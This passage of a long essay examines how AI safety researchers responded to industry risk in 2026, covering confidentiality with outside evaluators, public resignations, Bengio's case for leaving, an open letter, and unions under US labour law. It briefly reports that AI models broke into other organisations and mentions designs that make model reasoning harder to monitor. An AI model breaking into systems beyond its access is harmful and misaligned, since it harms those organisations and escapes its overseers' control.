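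Even a private conversation can expose an employee. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If only four people know that a team dropped a test, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, managers will have just four people to suspect. Apollo would do better to look for evidence in the company's records first, and OpenAI should promise not to try to identify the source. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may at least disclose the refusal publicly.

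An employee who is unsure whether she may share something needs a quick decision. A named officer could answer within two working days, and she could appeal a refusal to the board's safety committee. If the company later accuses her of breaking the rule, it should put the accusation in writing and let her answer it before a panel that includes someone from outside the company. It could protect its secrets during this process by suspending her access to them.

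Finally, the rule would define a good-faith mistake. Suppose a researcher sends METR a log file without noticing that one line describes the model's design, and reports the error that afternoon. METR can delete the file, and the company can give her a warning or more training, but she should keep her job. She would lose this protection if she sent the file to a competitor or lied about it when asked. Wang's account of the executive's email, if accurate, describes a mistake that the rule should cover. OpenAI has promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but without a definition its staff cannot know which mistakes it will forgive.

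## Resigning, staying or organising

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been trying to change the company from inside. That year, others with similar worries resigned in public, kept their jobs and said what they thought, or began to organise with colleagues.

### The resignations

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until 9 February. In a letter to colleagues, which he posted online, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he did not specify why he was leaving. He may have been protecting confidential information, but without a stated reason, outsiders had nothing to check and no particular change to ask Anthropic for. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its pledge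 to pause, and outsiders could not tell whether he had been referring to decisions like this.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week and raised more specific objections. In a New York Times essay, she objected to the company's plans for advertising and to ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. OpenAI could respond to these objections, and readers could judge its response.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a good deal of money, which makes it easier to believe he meant it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he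 said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would behave as responsibly. His complaint about Anthropic is more troubling for anyone who hopes that professional ethics will make AI safer, since it describes people who already take the danger seriously.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic. OpenAI relied on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thought AI had become too dangerous for that. He wanted companies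 to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's essay at length. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He also wanted people to look beyond rules and laws to the culture beneath them. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks there is "no hope" without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get round a rule will manage it.

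Robinson's criticism carries weight because he was responsible for much of OpenAI's detailed framework and its long published reports, and he still thought the company careless. But he accepted that asking a company to improve its culture gives it no reason to do so. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside.

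His proposal to hire safety experts from other industries would help most with familiar kinds of failure, such as a test environment with a gap in its network controls. It would help less with alignment, which he described to the podcast host Ezra Klein as a science problem that nobody yet knew how to solve. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI nevertheless called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

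### Speaking out without leaving

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

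People had resigned from AI companies with such warnings before, but Nolan points out that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. Anthropic could not easily describe these employees as bitter or out of date. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can verify. His remark about the missing plan is probably more useful, because Anthropic could publish a plan if it had one.

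Within days Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Their colleagues had been saying such things privately for some time. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a message from one Anthropic employee saying "Jacob took the group chat public". Coxon seems to have changed what people were willing to say much more than what they believed. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, thought many had kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist, and each person who spoke made it a little safer for the next to speak.

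It is consistent for a safety researcher to think that their industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone and to keep working in it, provided the industry will carry on regardless and the researcher can lower the risk. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. But if staff at every company reason this way about the other companies, they all stay and the race continues.

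### The argument over leaving

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped found modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He asked his readers to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards disaster.

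Bengio accepted that researchers had real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that a company must win because its rivals, or China, would be worse, since he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely. He invited researchers to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, or groups like it.

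He was therefore recruiting as well as advising. That doesn't make his advice wrong, and it gave his readers somewhere to work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but this is about 0.04% of the $518 billion that Anthropic had reportedly committed to computing, so a researcher who needs to study the most capable models may not be able to do it at LawZero.

There is an older and harsher version of the argument. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did more harm than good on average. His main reasons were these:

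- Engineers make AI systems more complicated, and connect them to more of the world, faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them.
- Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to turn into products.
- A researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give a colleague the idea of building it.
- Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff on to work they never signed up for.
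- A serious-looking safety team helps a company to recruit idealists, reassure politicians and attract customers.

Ellen called the last of these "safety-washing". It is the hardest to answer, because it applies even to a researcher whose work is excellent. OpenAI gained much credibility from its superalignment team, which reportedly never received anything close to the computing power it was promised.

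Some of the replies came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which was advertising jobs at these companies. Its representative thought that such jobs, even those outside safety, could be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turned the job down, someone less skilled and less worried would take it. He also thought that beliefs spread within an organisation, so a company with many worried employees would become more careful. He added that managers might take an ordinary engineer's fears more seriously than a safety researcher's, because they expect safety researchers to be afraid.

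Ellen answered that it was a mistake to treat this as one person's decision, and that a whole community would notice if career advisers stopped recommending the companies. He has a point, since the more people refuse, the harder it is for an employer to replace them, as the biologists' pause in 1974 suggests.

But gradual resignations can also weaken the people who remain. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, of whom 60 would refuse to build a model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. Over a year, 30 of the 60 resign in protest, one at a time, and the company replaces them with people who would build it. When the company orders the model built, only 15% of its researchers refuse, instead of 30%. If the 30 who resigned had stayed and threatened to leave together on the day of the order, the company would have faced losing 15% of its researchers at once, with another 15% refusing the work.

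A researcher who has decided to resign may therefore achieve more if she first tells her managers what would change her mind and finds out who would leave with her. This also has risks, since the company might cut off her access while it considers her demand.

The right choice also depends on the job. Someone who can delay a dangerous release, or who would be among the first to learn of one, has good reason to stay. The case for leaving is much stronger for someone who has lost most of her influence but whose name still reassures people. This is a particular problem for a person in Robinson's position, because the public relies on safety reports and whoever writes them lends the company credibility, even if it ignores her in private.

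### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, before any of the autumn's resignations, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to pause or slow down to exist later, but Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that they did not ask anyone to do so at the time. By September more than 1,300 people had signed.

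The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These companies compete fiercely, and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" for so many staff from different companies to agree.

However, the letter did not commit its signatories to anything, such as refusing work, resigning or supporting a pause if their own company needed one. The physicists who boycotted missile defence, by contrast, gave up the chance of a grant. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers. Their signatures are decent evidence that they think the tools are needed, but almost no evidence of what they would give up to get them used.

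### From letters to organisations

Some AI staff joked in September that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times. That month Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage.

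Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had already gone further by voting in May to unionise, a first for a leading AI company, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. They were mainly concerned about military use of the company's AI. Lovely thinks AI researchers are unusually powerful now, but that they are working to make themselves obsolete and will lose this power if they succeed.

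In the United States, unions represent 6% of private-sector workers but only 1.3% in professional and technical services, according to Kate Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. The usual explanation for why few technology workers unionise is that they are well paid and see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. Andrias cites research suggesting that professional pride can also lead them to organise. Many chose their careers because they thought technology would benefit society, and they feel betrayed when an employer uses it for something they consider harmful.

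Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has made the most detailed case for unions at AI companies. He thinks two employees could start one without official recognition by putting up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", and they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. Companies in most industries can replace strikers from a large pool of applicants, but he argues that top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave.

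A strike puts pressure on a company only if its researchers are hard to replace, in which case a resignation also does real damage. A common defence of staying assumes instead that someone else would take the job. Both claims can be partly true, because a company that could replace one researcher in a month might take years to replace fifty, which is a good reason for researchers to act together, whether by leaving or by striking.

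Alexander's best idea is that unions at different AI companies could negotiate limits on what their members will build. Executives fear that competition law would forbid them to agree to slow down, but he believes that negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI ordered its staff to build a looped transformer, a design that can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise do it first. OpenAI's union could ask Anthropic's whether its members would strike rather than build one. If they would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to worry about the other building one first.

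He admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it. A more immediate problem is that OpenAI's staff might have to reveal their company's plans to ask the question. OpenAI was investigating a leak about this kind of design when it dismissed the three researchers. The unions would do better to agree in advance, in general terms, that their members would not build any model whose reasoning people could not monitor.

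A staff organisation could also make a company's promises more credible. Anthropic was able to rewrite its pledge to pause because the consequences were bearable. If several hundred researchers had promised to stop work if the company weakened the pledge, the consequences would have been far more serious.

### What US labour law protects

The main law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. A company may not dismiss two researchers for jointly asking for better working conditions. The act does not cover independent contractors, who do some of the testing at AI companies, or supervisors, which roughly means people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. The exclusion of supervisors may leave the employees whose departure would hurt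 a company most with the least protection. Hubinger and Marks, for example, both lead teams, so a court might decide that they are supervisors.

Everything then depends on what counts as a working condition. Alexander thinks that many safety demands qualify. He is a psychiatrist by training, and his account is a layman's reading of the law, so staff would need a labour lawyer's advice before relying on it. On his reading, the demands divide roughly like this:

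| What staff might demand | Is it a workplace issue? |
|---|---|
| Fair procedures before the company disciplines or dismisses anyone | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Enough people on the safety team | Yes |
| Limits on using AI to automate AI research | Yes, because it would replace the researchers themselves |
| No models whose reasoning people cannot monitor | Doubtful, unless staff can link it to their own conditions |
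| A pause because AI might kill everyone | Probably not |

The last row is there because, as Alexander understands the law, a general disaster counts as a workplace issue only if it would harm conditions at the company more than it harmed everything else. This looks absurd, since a disaster that killed employees would affect their working conditions. He also counts requirements for audits as workplace issues, which seems optimistic, because an audit of a model's hacking skills changes very little about anyone's job.

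A petition at Meta in May 2026 had a much stronger basis, because having one's keystrokes logged by an employer is clearly a working condition. More than 1,600 employees objected to the company's recording their computer use in order to train AI, according to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*.

Staff can still strike over an issue unrelated to the workplace, but the company may dismiss them for it. Even in a protected strike, it may hire replacements and keep them afterwards. Alexander doubts that this matters much, because dismissing dozens of leading researchers would be expensive and make national news. That may be right for famous researchers, but a junior researcher on a work visa is easier to replace and has more to lose, so she would be unwise to rely on her employer's fear of bad publicity.

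To force a company to recognise it officially, a union would normally have to win a majority in a secret ballot. The company would then have to bargain in good faith, though it need not agree to anything. Alexander says that recognised unions have broader exemptions from competition law but less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. He expects AI staff to prefer the informal kind. He concedes that his looped-transformer example may be on the edge of legality, especially if it looked like a secret deal between the two chief executives, but thinks the courts would be slow and the penalties weak. Researchers who tried it would risk their jobs if he is wrong.

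### How a union differs from a professional body

A union exists to serve its members, while a profession, in Davis's account, exists to serve a moral ideal and holds its members to standards they might prefer to avoid. If a company accused a researcher of hiding a failed test, her union would defend her, but a professional body should investigate and punish her if she did it.

The ACM can expel a member but cannot make an employer do anything, whereas a union can stop work. Freidson thought that professionals needed control over something their employer could not easily get elsewhere in order to act on their principles. A union could give researchers that control collectively, without a licence or an exam.

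But a union might not use this power for the public's benefit. Most staff at an AI company are not safety researchers, and many own shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If a union had to vote on a long pause just before such a sale, its members' own wealth would be at stake, and they might well settle for a pay rise and a promise of more consultation instead.

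A professional body and a union could make up for each other's weaknesses. The professional body, with members from many employers and some who have no employer, could write a standard for the evidence a company needs before it releases a dangerous model, and leave any strikes to the union. The union could rely on that standard instead of deciding for itself what is safe, and insist on a contract that stops the company from firing anyone for refusing to sign a report that falls short of it.

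### What has changed so far

These actions attracted a lot of attention, especially Coxon's. Senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations into AI, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency to regulate it. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, and his essay led to an appearance on a major podcast. Such attention can eventually lead to laws, but it is not evidence that a company has changed what it does.

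OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in August because their models had broken into other organisations. This was before Coxon resigned, so the pauses cannot be credited to him. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out during these events, but it did not ask for a pause, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the letter a month earlier, but he was not breaking his word, because the signatories had promised so little.

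The commitments to embed outside evaluators are the most likely success. Amodei made his on 12 September in an essay calling for slower progress, days after Coxon's post and while staff were urging executives to pause. Altman quickly matched it, and both companies later followed through by signing agreements with METR. The timing suggests that pressure from staff helped. However, Amodei was also responding to the break-ins, and he may have started writing the 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned. Separating these causes would require internal documents or candid accounts from executives.

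Robinson's effect is even harder to see. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, but it had already pledged, before he left, to embed evaluators. A better test is whether OpenAI starts hiring people who have kept aircraft or reactors safe, since he was the one who asked for that.

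Criticism also led Anthropic to promise changes to its draft federal AI bill, and Wiblin urged its staff to keep up the pressure. So far the company has offered to let states set standards for evaluators and require kill switches, but not to let them halt training, which was Wiblin's main concern.

Protests by Google's staff against military work have had one clear success and one clear failure. In 2018 they led the company to give up the Project Maven contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees demanded that Google refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, and the vote in Britain followed in May. Google still agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use". Six other companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, accepted similar deals, so the Pentagon would have had other suppliers even if Google had refused.
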